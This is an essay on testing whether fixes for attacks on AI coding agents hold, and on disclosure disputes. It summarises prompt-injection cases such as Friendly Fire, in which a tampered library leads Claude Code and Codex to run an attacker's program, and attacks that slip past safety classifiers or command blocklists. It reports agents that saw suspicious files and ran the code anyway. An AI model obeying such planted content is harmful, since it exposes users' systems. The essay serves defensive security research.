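Agent builds go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.198 on 1 July 2026, and by 12 August veganmosfet was testing 2.1.228. Even neighbouring builds can behave differently. According to NoCode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, version 2.1.198 introduced a timer that let the agent answer its own questions if the user was away for 60 seconds, and Anthropic reversed this in 2.1.200. A test in which the agent asks the user a question could therefore end differently in 2.1.199 and 2.1.200, although neither change was a security fix.

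An attack on an old build still matters to people who have pinned that build, but it is not evidence that a later fix is inadequate.

Vendors sometimes dismiss a setup as unusual, and usage figures can show whether it is. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A finder who demonstrates an attack in either setup is therefore testing one that many customers use.

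Defaults change too. Auto mode was optional in July, but on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Within a few weeks, a finding about an optional setting had become a finding about the default, though nobody had repeated the test.

### What can differ between two setups

The model's name and the harness version identify only part of a configuration. The table lists the main factors, with an example of how each could change a result.

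| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | In veganmosfet's test, Opus 5 did the work while a different model, Sonnet 5, judged whether its actions were safe |
| Harness version | Claude Code's standing instructions shrank by 80%, according to Willison |
| Permission mode | In Trajectory Labs' tests, attacks on Codex succeeded less than a third as often with an automatic reviewer as with full access |
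| Connected tools | An agent without a mail tool can't send mail, whatever it reads |
| Interactive or unattended use | A person at the keyboard may stop an action that an automated job would let through |
| Memory | Text saved in one chat can affect the next |
| Account tier | Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise and API customers when it became the default on other plans |
| Region | A vendor may release a model or feature later in some countries |
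| Staged rollout | Two users with the same build may get different behaviour because the vendor has switched on a change for only one of them |

The same attack can therefore have very different success rates in different products. In July 2026, Singh, Yang and Chen published tests of malicious issue reports on three coding agents, Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the malicious issues got past every defence over 4,176 runs, but that the figure for Codex Desktop was 79.2%. It also notes that the researchers didn't test Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex. The Codex Desktop figure shouldn't be quoted for Codex CLI just because the products share a name.

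None of the rejections in that study came from the harnesses' own defences, but in veganmosfet's ten runs, all the blocks came from the classifier in the harness. The factor most worth changing in a retest depends on which part of the agent stopped the earlier attacks.

### Testing 72 setups, or fewer

Suppose a vendor announces a fix for an agent that offers four models and three permission modes, and customers still use three versions of the harness on two operating systems. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 setups. Ruling out a success rate of 2% or more would take 149 clean runs per setup, or 10,728 in total. At two and a half minutes per run, the length of Brave's demonstration, the test would last more than 18 days. Testing with memory on and off, and in interactive and unattended use, would raise the total to 288 setups and 42,912 runs.

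A finder whose attack works 60% of the time needs far fewer runs. Three attempts on a setup have a 94% chance of producing at least one success, so a quick search of all 72 setups would take 216 runs.

The vendor can't close this gap by pooling the runs. If the attack failed in all 10,728, its average success rate across the 72 setups would probably be below 0.03%. But the rate could still be 2% in one setup and zero in the other 71, and an attacker who knew this would look for people using the vulnerable one.

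Most persistence claims are narrow enough that a tester can ignore most of the 72 configurations. If the finder says the newest version still has the flaw, the tester should test that version with its default settings. If the finder says the flaw affects other models, the tester should keep the mode, harness version and operating system fixed and try the other three models.

For a broader claim, the tester can start from the reported setup and change one factor at a time. That takes nine setups: the original, three with other models, two with other modes, two with other versions and one with the other operating system. At 149 runs each, that is 1,341 runs. This method would miss a behaviour that appears only when two settings are changed together, such as a new model in an unattended job. Pairwise testing, a common method for ordinary software, covers every pair of settings at least once.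 Here it takes 12 setups, or 1,788 runs.

Usage and the vendor's advice can help determine which configurations to test. Any set should include the vendor's current default and the setup it recommends for security. If the attack works in the recommended setup, the vendor can hardly blame the customer's choices.

Some combinations of model and Claude Code version can't be tested. Anthropic says Opus 5 requires Claude Code 2.1.219 or later, so nobody can run it on a build from early July. Someone who compares the older Opus 4.8 on version 2.1.199 with Opus 5 on 2.1.219 has changed both the model and the Claude Code version. Also running Opus 4.8 on 2.1.219 would show which change mattered.

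### A checking procedure

1. Reproduce the original attack on the old build, if it still exists. An attack that no longer works there can't show anything about the fix by failing on the new build.
2. Run the same attack on the fixed build in the original setup, and confirm that it fails.
3. Change one factor and run the attack again. Return to the original setup before changing another.
4. Run harmless controls alongside the attacks.
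5. Log the date, all version numbers, the settings and every tool call.
6. Ask someone outside both organisations to repeat the test while the embargo lasts.

The first three steps can produce several patterns:

| Old build, original setup | Fixed build, original setup | Fixed build, other setup | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Works | The fix doesn't cover the other setup |
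| Works | Works | Works | The fix failed, or hasn't reached this tester |
| Works | Fails | Fails | No evidence of persistence, within the limits of the number of trials |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The behaviour exists in the other setup, but the test can't show what the fix changed |
| No longer exists | Fails | Works | The behaviour exists in the other setup; the finder's earlier records are the only evidence about the original |

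In every row where the attack works in the other setup, the finder has proved that the behaviour exists there. The earlier columns help explain why.

The test needs two controls. The first is a set of harmless tasks that the agent ought to complete, since it may resist an attack only because the test is broken or because it now refuses ordinary work. The second is a run without the attacker's text. If the agent still takes the same harmful action, the text wasn't the cause.

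The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test of prompt injection in coding agents, has 35 samples with hostile instructions and ten without. The agents work in a container with no network connection, where the testers plant fake secrets. If one appears in an agent's output, the testers know the agent leaked it, and no real secret is exposed. As of the April 2026 evaluation report, no agent had raised a false alarm over a harmless sample.

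veganmosfet's write-up is a good example of logging. It gives the Claude Code version, the model, the reasoning-effort setting, the operating system and a separate log for each of the ten runs. The attack worked in six of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. In all ten, the agent tried to run the untrusted code, and the classifier blocked it four times. So the attack might work nearly every time in a mode without the classifier, and a finder could test that prediction by changing one setting.

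veganmosfet also recorded the classifier's verdicts in two runs. It blocks any action with a severity rating above 50, and it rated the decisive command at 78 in one run and 15 in the other. The agent had packaged its work differently, so the classifier saw a different command. A bare count of six successes and four failures would have left this out, and a vendor trying to repair the classifier would need to know it.

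The outsider should build the setup from the finder's written record, on a new account. If the finder left out a setting that matters, the attack will probably fail, and both sides can look for the missing detail before publication. Repeating the test on the finder's own computer would hide the omission.

### When the vendor changes a hosted service silently

The procedure fails at the first step if the agent runs on the vendor's servers. For example, nobody outside Perplexity or OpenAI can run last month's version of Comet or ChatGPT. Vendors also retire models. This Week in Claude's *Opus 4.8, dynamic workflows, and a $65B Series H* warned users that Anthropic would retire two Claude 4 models on 15 June 2026, after which a finder could no longer rerun an attack on them through Anthropic's service.

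Claude Code is only a partial exception. Users can keep an old version of the harness on their own computers, but the model and one of the defences run elsewhere. Anthropic's servers check the web pages, files and other material that the agent reads, and add a warning for the model when something looks like an injection. Anthropic could improve that check without changing the version number. A test of version 2.1.199 in December might therefore give a different result from the same test in July.

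If an attack on a hosted agent stops working, the vendor may have fixed the flaw, or it may have replaced the model for an unrelated reason. The finder's account may be in a trial group. The vendor's abuse detection may also have flagged the repeated attacks and restricted that one account, in which case everyone else is still exposed.

A finder can prepare for this by running the attack several times a day from the first report, with a harmless control each time. If an attack that normally works 60% of the time fails in all ten of one day's runs, something has almost certainly changed, because chance alone would produce that result on about one day in 10,000. A second account on another plan or in another country can show whether the change reached everyone. The finder still won't know what the vendor changed, but can ask about a specific date.

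Only the vendor's logs can show which model and classifier handled a session, whether a server-side check flagged the hostile text, and whether the account was in a trial group. They may also show whether anyone else used the attack before the fix. A vendor that can't reproduce a report, as GitHub initially couldn't with the Copilot leak, may learn more by looking up the finder's session than by repeating the attack. The finder can help by providing session identifiers and exact times.

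If the current service still does what the vendor said it would no longer do, one recorded instance proves that the behaviour persists. It is harder for an outsider to establish that the old fix never worked, because that depends on a version nobody can now run.

### Friendly Fire

On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published an attack called Friendly Fire. They altered a copy of an open-source library and asked a coding agent to test the library's security. The agent ran the attacker's program on the computer where it was working. They had this result in several setups:

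| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Harness versions | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | 0.142.4 |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| Permission mode | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Operating system | Linux | Linux |
| Plugins and other additions | None | None |

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it then worked unchanged on the other three models. This is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than four separately written attacks would have been, since those might have shown only that the researchers could find an attack for each model.

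The researchers don't list which of the 12 possible combinations of four Claude Code versions and three models they ran. They repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success" but give no counts. That is enough to show that the behaviour existed, but readers can't tell how often the attacks worked.

The versions listed are only the ones the researchers tested, as The Hacker News (2026) explains. They are easy to mistake for the range of vulnerable versions in an ordinary security advisory, where a user outside the range is safe. There are 79 version numbers between 2.1.116 and 2.1.196, and it would be odd if the attack worked on those two versions but on none of the builds between them. Users also had no reason to think that moving to 2.1.200 would protect them.

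AI Now calls the setups "out-of-the-box", meaning the agents had no plugins or custom settings files, but users still had to turn on auto mode or auto-review themselves. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* describes these as the default modes. Auto mode wasn't yet a default in July, but it was for many Claude Code users five weeks later.

In *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, Vaughan (2026) argues that Codex CLI's default settings block the attack. This doesn't contradict AI Now's finding, because AI Now tested Codex with auto-review on. In that mode, a classifier decides on requests that would otherwise go to a person, including requests to run a command with fewer sandbox restrictions. Repeating AI Now's test with auto-review off and everything else unchanged would test Vaughan's argument. One successful attack would refute it, but supporting it would take many runs in which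 the attack fails.

### A report outside both vendors' programmes

In their disclosure section, Milanov and Khlaaf write that the attack fell outside the scope of Anthropic's and OpenAI's security disclosure policies. They contacted both companies anyway and offered to help them verify or reproduce it. The section doesn't include a date for this contact or any mention of a reply or embargo. They say they prioritized publication so that users could protect themselves quickly. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for comment when it published, and neither appears to have replied publicly since.

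The researchers were probably right about Anthropic. For commands that need approval, its documentation tells users they are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands", and the company later closed Rehberger's report on auto mode as informative. The Next Web's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026) reports that Anthropic has not commented publicly on that report either.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Friendly Fire might have met the 50% threshold in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, but it is impossible to tell without a success rate. Counting the trials would have made it easier for OpenAI to accept or refuse the report on its merits.

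Outsiders can try to reproduce the attack, because AI Now published its test files with the harmful part removed and offers the original to AI companies and researchers on request. It is sensible to start with the harmless version, but an agent that inspects a program before running it may be less likely to object to that version. If the attack succeeds with the public files, the result would therefore need to be confirmed with the original, in an isolated environment.

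### Can a model update fix it?

AI Now concludes that such flaws "cannot be remediated at the model level". The tests alone can't establish this, because the four models that failed were all available at the same time, and a later model might refuse to run the program. Roey Eliyahu, the head of Salt Security, told ITPro that an attack working unchanged on two vendors' products points to "a structural property of how these agents work". Such an attack is evidence for his view, but similar training methods may also produce similar faults that better training would reduce.

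Developers have found no reliable way for any model to tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, which is the stronger support for the claim that the behaviour persists in other configurations. In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 detected discrepancies in the added files and ran the program anyway. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, agrees that developers can't eliminate the problem through training.

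But a weakness that no update can fully remove may still become much rarer. In Trajectory Labs' July tests, with the automatic reviewers off, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex as they did on average against Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code. The harnesses also differed, but Anthropic says the results mainly reflect the models.

Both studies tested Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Friendly Fire worked on it in early July, but none of Trajectory's attacks did in version 2.1.205, the latest on 17 July. Trajectory gave the agents a browser and tested for harm such as stolen data or fraud, while AI Now asked for a review of code. The results are therefore compatible, and they don't show that Anthropic fixed Friendly Fire in between. When Anthropic published Trajectory's result, Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any version of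 auto mode could stop an agent from following a project's plausible advice to fetch a malicious package, which is much closer to Friendly Fire than to a browser test.

The August attacks on Opus 5 support AI Now's broader point, since a newer model and a newer harness still ran strangers' code in most of a small number of runs. But these were different attacks, and veganmosfet called Opus 5 in auto mode the hardest prompt-injection challenge so far. By the three standards for a fix, a model update could very likely stop the Friendly Fire files as published and might stop many variants, but AI Now is probably right that no update to current kinds of model will stop the whole class. The evidence does not support reading "cannot be remediated" to mean that updates make no difference.

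A direct test would run the unchanged attack on a later model in the same harness and mode, then let the attacker adapt it. If the original attack failed and the adapted one worked, the update would have met only the instance standard.

Mahammadli disagrees with AI Now about the implications for security work. He thinks the danger comes from one common arrangement, in which the same process reads untrusted material, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect them. A company could instead have the agent review code in an isolated container that holds no passwords. The attacker's program might still run there, but there would be little for it to steal.

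AI Now anticipates the objection that a sandbox would prevent the harm, arguing that attackers can escape from sandboxes and citing two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. Those flaws were real, but Friendly Fire ends once the attacker's program has run and doesn't attempt an escape. AI Now is therefore predicting that the same harm would persist in a well-isolated setup, and hasn't yet tested this.

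## Who can settle a dispute, and when should the finder publish?

No outside body routinely rules on whether a vendor has fixed an agent properly. Several organizations can help in narrower ways, such as by reproducing the attack, warning the public or giving the flaw an identifier. They can do little if a vendor doesn't respond, so publication is usually the strongest pressure a finder can apply.

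| Body | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty platform | Reproduce the attack, reopen a report, contact the vendor | Make the vendor answer or change the product |
| CERT/CC | Contact vendors, publish a warning, assign a CVE | Order a fix |
| CVE Program | Decide whether a flaw gets an identifier, mark a record as disputed | Order a fix or test one |
| National authority in the EU | Receive compulsory reports of flaws that attackers are using | Reject a fix under the reporting rules alone |
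| Court | Award damages, enforce a contract, stop a publication | Act unless somebody brings a case |

### CERT/CC and the MS-Agent flaw

A finder who can't make progress with a vendor can ask CERT/CC to intervene. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a standard. It warns the vendor before publishing and posts the vendor's statement even when the two disagree. It can also decline a case.

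MS-Agent, an open-source framework from ModelScope, lets people build agents that run commands on their computers. Itamar Yochpaz found that text in a document or web page could lead such an agent to run an attacker's commands. The framework checked each command against a list of forbidden patterns, but a carefully written command could get past the list. CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and never received a statement. On 2 March, 46 days later, it published *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) under the identifier CVE-2026-2256.

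Users got a warning and some advice, but no safe version to install. CERT/CC told them to run the agent in a sandbox with few privileges and to replace the list of forbidden commands with a strict list of permitted ones. This advice is in effect an outside opinion on what a proper fix would look like, but ModelScope is free to ignore it. In Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Agent Vulnerability Raises New Security Questions for Autonomous Tool Frameworks* (2026), Yagub Rahimov, the head of Polygraf AI, went further and asked whether the agent needed to run shell commands at all.

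Finders can also follow CERT/CC's advice without involving CERT/CC. According to its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a vendor counts as non-responsive after at least two weeks of silence if an agreed publication date has passed. If the two sides never agreed on a date, the finder should allow six weeks from the vendor's last reply. If the vendor explicitly declines to act, the finder's implied obligation to keep coordinating ends. But CERT/CC calls the embargo a courtesy only where no binding agreement exists, and a finder who has accepted a bounty programme's terms may have made such an agreement.

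### When the vendor assigns its own CVEs

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products, according to its assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). When an outsider reports a flaw in ChatGPT or Claude Code, the company that made the product therefore decides first whether the flaw is a vulnerability that should get a CVE. This is a clear conflict of interest, because a CVE alerts customers' security staff to it.

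There is a reasonable case for the arrangement, since the vendor usually knows the product best and outsiders sometimes obtain CVEs for bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer program, values its own authority partly because it keeps bogus CVEs away, according to a summary of lead developer Daniel Stenberg's *Inside a CVE dispute*.

Under the CVE Program rules, a vendor's refusal has different effects before and after publication. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies it is a vulnerability, the finder must open a dispute. If the vendor admits the vulnerability but won't assign a CVE, a finder with its own numbering authority may be able to assign one without a dispute, and others can ask an assigner of last resort. A vendor can therefore delay a CVE longer by denying the flaw than by admitting it.

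Once the flaw is public, the vendor has only 72 hours to decide whether to assign a CVE before the supervising Root takes over the decision. If the Root finds that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must get another authority to assign the CVE within 72 hours of learning of the vendor's refusal. The two periods total about six days if the finder tells the Root promptly. OpenAI assigned no CVE for the Codex flaw that Elad Meged presented at Black Hat, but because the flaw is public, Meged could ask a Root to review it.

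The dispute procedure is slower. Under the CVE Program's (2022) policy, the numbering authority has three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally five more to decide it. The loser can appeal to a Root, then to a Top-Level Root, each following the same procedure. Three full rounds take 24 business days, nearly five weeks, and any round can run over. A Council of Roots may then take the case, and its decision is final. If a challenge succeeds but the authority won't change the record, the program adds a "disputed" tag and an explanation.

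So a finder who wants an identifier quickly has a reason to publish first, which conflicts with the aim of coordinated disclosure.

Private disputes can still end in the finder's favour. In January 2026 the CVE Program's board discussed a case in which a vendor did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability. A second numbering authority disputed this on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. Board members also said that the 72-hour clock starts only after someone determines that a vulnerability exists. Some complained that disputes ran through long email threads that were hard to track. The minutes don't name the companies.

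Some of the rules also favour assigning a CVE. Other authorities should normally accept a vendor's statement that a vulnerability exists, but the rules have no equivalent for a vendor's denial. An authority that can't decide should assign the CVE. Since 25 August 2026, a vendor has had to offer a way to request a CVE without accepting terms that restrict disclosure, or lose its right of first refusal. A bounty form with terms like Anthropic's, which forbid unauthorised publication, would not meet this requirement on its own.

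A CVE record should list the fixed version, but the CVE program doesn't test whether the fix is adequate. A patch doesn't prove the finder right either, since according to the dispute policy, a vendor might patch a bug that was never a vulnerability.

### Mindgard and Cursor

On 15 December 2025 the AI security company Mindgard found a flaw in the Windows version of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Opening a project was enough to make Cursor run a program planted in the project's main folder, if the program had the same name as Git, the tool that tracks changes to code. The flaw involved no prompt injection, so anyone could check a fix in one attempt.

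Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) describes what happened next. Mindgard reported the flaw the same day and got no answer for a month. After Mindgard asked on LinkedIn for a contact, Cursor's security chief replied on 15 January that an automatic invitation to the company's private bounty programme had failed. Mindgard resubmitted the report through HackerOne, the platform that ran the programme. The report was closed a day later as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report.

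HackerOne confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details, and it contacted the company again in March. Mindgard heard nothing more from Cursor. It told HackerOne on 1 June that it intended to publish, and it published everything on 14 July, 211 days after the first report.

Under CERT/CC's guideline, Mindgard could have treated Cursor as non-responsive from 26 February, six weeks after the security chief's reply. It waited another four and a half months, which does not seem hasty. But its timeline includes no request for help from a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and no direct warning to Cursor of the publication date like the one Brave gave Perplexity, although HackerOne may have passed a warning on.

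A bigger weakness is that Mindgard published 75 days after its last retest, which confirmed the flaw in version 3.2.16 on 30 April. A customer's forum post, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), cites press reports in which a Cursor spokesperson said the company had "addressed" the flaw on 13 July. If that date is right, Cursor fixed the flaw the day before Mindgard reported it as unfixed.

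In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor said the report was outside its bounty's scope because customers decide which projects to open, under a "shared responsibility model". It pointed out that the attack worked only on Windows and needed a malicious file with one exact name. Customers worried about hostile projects could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor also admitted that it should have told Mindgard its decision sooner. The original statement didn't mention a fix.

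Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) that customers can share responsibility only for decisions they can see. Developers open strangers' projects every day to read them and don't expect that to run anything. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people use Cursor for. Mindgard also listed other tools, including Git Credential Manager Core and GitPython, whose makers had taken responsibility for correcting the same kind of mistake.

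Mindgard has the better argument, even allowing for its interest in selling AI security testing. Cursor was entitled to refuse a bounty, but CERT/CC advises vendors to handle an out-of-scope report normally if they can fix the flaw, and Cursor could fix this one. Cursor's point about narrow conditions is still fair, because most of its millions of users were unlikely to open such a project.

The forum post came from a customer whose security team had suspended use of Cursor and wouldn't accept press reports as evidence of a fix. The customer's test suggested that the planted program no longer ran, even with Workspace Trust off, but the only protection in the official statement was Workspace Trust. In August, Cursor confirmed in the same discussion that it had changed the code so the editor no longer looked for Git in the opened folder. It told users to install version 3.13.25 or later but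 didn't say whether that was the first repaired version.

A third party, the security company VulnCheck, published the CVE record, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), three days after Mindgard's post, with a score of 8.8 under CVSS 3.1. As last updated on 28 July, the record lists only version 3.2.16 as affected and gives no fixed version. Another field marks every unlisted version as affected by default, so some scanners could keep flagging copies of Cursor that are already fixed.

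### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues point out in *Get Ready* (2026) that companies have mostly shared information about vulnerabilities voluntarily. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has made some of this sharing compulsory. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

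A manufacturer must now report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

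Most disputes over agents would not trigger these duties. A flaw is "actively exploited" only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on somebody's system without permission. Finders' demonstrations don't count because they target the finders' own accounts and machines. Mindgard, for instance, planted a harmless calculator program on its own computer. A vendor with no evidence of a real attack can therefore leave a demonstrated flaw open for months without having to report it to the authorities.

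The Act reaches some hosted agents but probably not all. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* notes that this includes "remote data processing solutions". These are remote services that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The Act probably covers Claude Code and Comet, which people install, along with at least some of the servers behind them. An agent that people use only through a website is more likely to fall outside the Act, which generally leaves standalone online services to other EU law. The same model could therefore be covered when it runs behind a desktop program but not when a customer uses it in a browser.

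The reporting rules set no standard for an adequate fix. The final report has to describe the security update or other measure, but the manufacturer doesn't have to show that reworded attacks fail. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to remediate vulnerabilities without delay, test their products regularly and run a coordinated disclosure policy, and national market authorities will be able to demand corrections. An authority could then, in principle, find that blocking one email wasn't remediation. Nobody yet knows whether any authority will interpret the requirement that way for prompt injection.

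### Courts and legal protection for testers

A court could go further than any of these bodies, for example by ordering a vendor to hand over its logs or compensate a customer for stolen data. But none of the agent disputes described so far appears to have reached court, and the vendor would probably release several new versions of the product before a lawsuit ended.

Courts can act quickly to stop a finder from publishing. In August 2008 a federal judge in Boston temporarily barred three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from presenting flaws in the local transit system's fare cards at a conference. Ten days later another judge declined to extend the order, but the conference had already ended.

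Finders in the United States have some protection from prosecution. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, meaning testing for security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries.

It is uncertain whether protection for good-faith security research covers testing AI agents. If a vendor insists that obeying a hidden instruction isn't a security flaw, it becomes easier to argue that the person testing for it wasn't doing security research. Copyright law has a similar gap. US rules exempt good-faith security research from the ban on bypassing technical locks, but in October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against a separate exemption for research into bias and other untrustworthy behaviour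 in generative AI.

The finder's legal risk also depends on where the test runs. Mindgard could test Cursor on its own computer, but anyone who tests ChatGPT's connectors uses OpenAI's servers and often a third company's mail service. Anthropic's promise not to take legal action against good-faith finders, for example, can't bind Google. Finders can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by using only their own accounts and stopping once the harm is clear.

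### Whose deadline applies

Finders' policies and vendors' terms give different people the last word on publication.

| Policy | When the finder can publish |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report, with exceptions |
| Google Project Zero | On day 90 if there is no patch; otherwise 30 days after the patch |
| Zenity | After 90 days or when a fix is released, whichever comes first |
| RCE Security | After 14 days without a reply; otherwise after 45 days |
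| Anthropic's main bounty | When Anthropic confirms in writing |
| OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules | When OpenAI authorises it, with a target of 90 days |

RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy* bases the short first deadline on the company's past cases. In 95% of them, a vendor that hadn't replied within 14 days was unlikely ever to reply. The company may extend the 45-day period if the vendor gives a good reason.

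Zenity refuses to use any reporting channel that would bind it to confidentiality. It decides for itself whether to extend the 90-day disclosure period, and it offers to include the vendor's comment even when the vendor denies that the vulnerability exists. It apparently does grant extensions. In the Comet case, it confirmed Perplexity's second patch 114 days after its report and published after that.

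When the two sides disagree about a fix, Zenity's rule allows publication on day 90 whoever is right, so a vendor gains no extra secrecy by announcing a weak fix. Under Anthropic's terms, a finder who thinks a fix has failed still needs Anthropic's permission to tell anyone. In return, the terms offer the finder a chance of payment and a clearer promise of legal protection, which a student is likely to need more than a company with its own lawyers.

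### Four ways to handle a disputed fix

When the vendor says it has fixed the flaw but the finder's retest indicates otherwise, extending the embargo makes sense if the vendor is responding and has a believable plan. CERT/CC advises finders to consider how responsive the vendor has been, and not to wait indefinitely for one that is making no progress. In return for an extension, the finder can ask the vendor to take steps such as warning customers in the interim or searching its logs for earlier attacks.

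The finder could instead publish without the technical details, naming the product, the harm, the retest results and anything users can do to protect themselves. This suits an agent whose users can disconnect a mailbox or turn off a tool while they wait for a fix. Withholding the details would have protected Cursor's users less, because a one-sentence description of the flaw was nearly enough to reproduce it.

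Full publication lets customers and other researchers check both sides' claims. It is easiest to justify when the vendor has refused to act or stopped replying, and when users can protect themselves with the details. Mindgard, for example, told companies in its post how to block the planted program with Windows' own controls. Only the vendor can block an attack on most hosted agents, so the finder loses little there by withholding the attack's exact wording for a while.

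When someone bypasses a fix, the finder has to decide whether to give the vendor a new deadline. Project Zero doesn't give one for a variant. That rule would have been harsh on OpenAI, which fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025. The details would have come out in early September, so when Radware reported the bypass, ZombieAgent, on 26 September, it would have gone straight into the public report, 81 days before OpenAI fixed it.

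Restarting the clock every time, on the other hand, could let a vendor block one wording after another and keep the underlying weakness private for years. A fair compromise would be to keep the old deadline if one reasonable change would have stopped both attacks, perhaps with a short grace period like Project Zero's 14 days, and to start a new clock if the new attack needs a different repair. The finder and vendor will sometimes disagree about which case applies, so it helps to agree on the rule when the finder submits the first report.

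### Do embargoes still protect users?

An embargo is useful only while attackers don't know about the flaw. In 2026 several open-source maintainers began to doubt that they could still safely assume attackers didn't know, because so many people were searching the same code with the same AI models.

Writing as someone who coordinates fixes for large projects, Stanley (2026) said in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, that the flood of reports was causing more accidental leaks. Developers were also pasting embargoed details into public AI services to get help with patches. Stanley added that handling reports in the open would let far more people share the work.

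Later in the thread, Bachmeyer (2026) quoted Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux. Lang's team had seen several independent groups using AI report the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Bachmeyer concluded that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public, because an attacker could find it with the same tool and wouldn't report it, and because secrecy slows down the patch.

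A participant posting as ROI AI objected that public reports pressure maintainers and help attackers, and said they had seen little evidence of duplicates. Stanley relayed other arguments for keeping embargoes. Some AI companies promise not to learn from business customers' prompts. New data took around six months to reach the public models, longer than his projects' 90-day limit. Searching with AI still takes time and money, so people won't necessarily find every flaw they could. Stanley decided to keep embargoes, but only where necessary.

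A longer embargo gives attackers more time to find the flaw. If the chance that an attacker finds it is 5% each week, the chance that one finds it during the embargo is about 28% over 45 days and 48% over 90. Nobody knows the real weekly figure, and it surely differs from flaw to flaw. But a vendor that can release a fix in two weeks should not take 90 days just because the policy allows it.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises a related argument by computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that projects need to patch and release faster because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. This weakens the case for publishing without details. It also puts users at risk before any announcement, because an open-source project's fix may be visible in its code before they have installed it.

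OpenAI's proposal keeps the embargo but makes it easier to end. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI published a five-stage plan in October 2026 for critical flaws in widely used software. The plan followed the discovery of flaws in PHP, a language many websites use. Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had independently found one of them, Calif with an OpenAI model. Under the plan, those involved would reconsider the timetable if a flaw leaked, attackers used it, a public patch revealed it or work on the repair stalled. Before release, they would also have AI models search the patch for bypasses and variants. OpenAI wrote the plan for other people's software, but finders have been asking agent vendors for that last step.

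These arguments apply unevenly to agents. An attacker can use AI to search the published code of Gemini CLI or MS-Agent, much as Bachmeyer describes. A hosted agent's code and patches are private, so attackers have fewer clues. But they can still try thousands of hostile emails on their own accounts without seeing the code, and automated searches for effective wordings already work well. The case for a long embargo is therefore weakest for a general kind of prompt injection that many people are probably trying already. It is stronger for an unusual mistake in one vendor's servers, which the vendor can repair before anyone else has reason to look for it.

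### Assessors inside the companies

Outside finders can't see a vendor's old builds or logs, but a few other outsiders may now be able to. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees, according to Anthropic's announcement *An update on independent evaluators*. The following month OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

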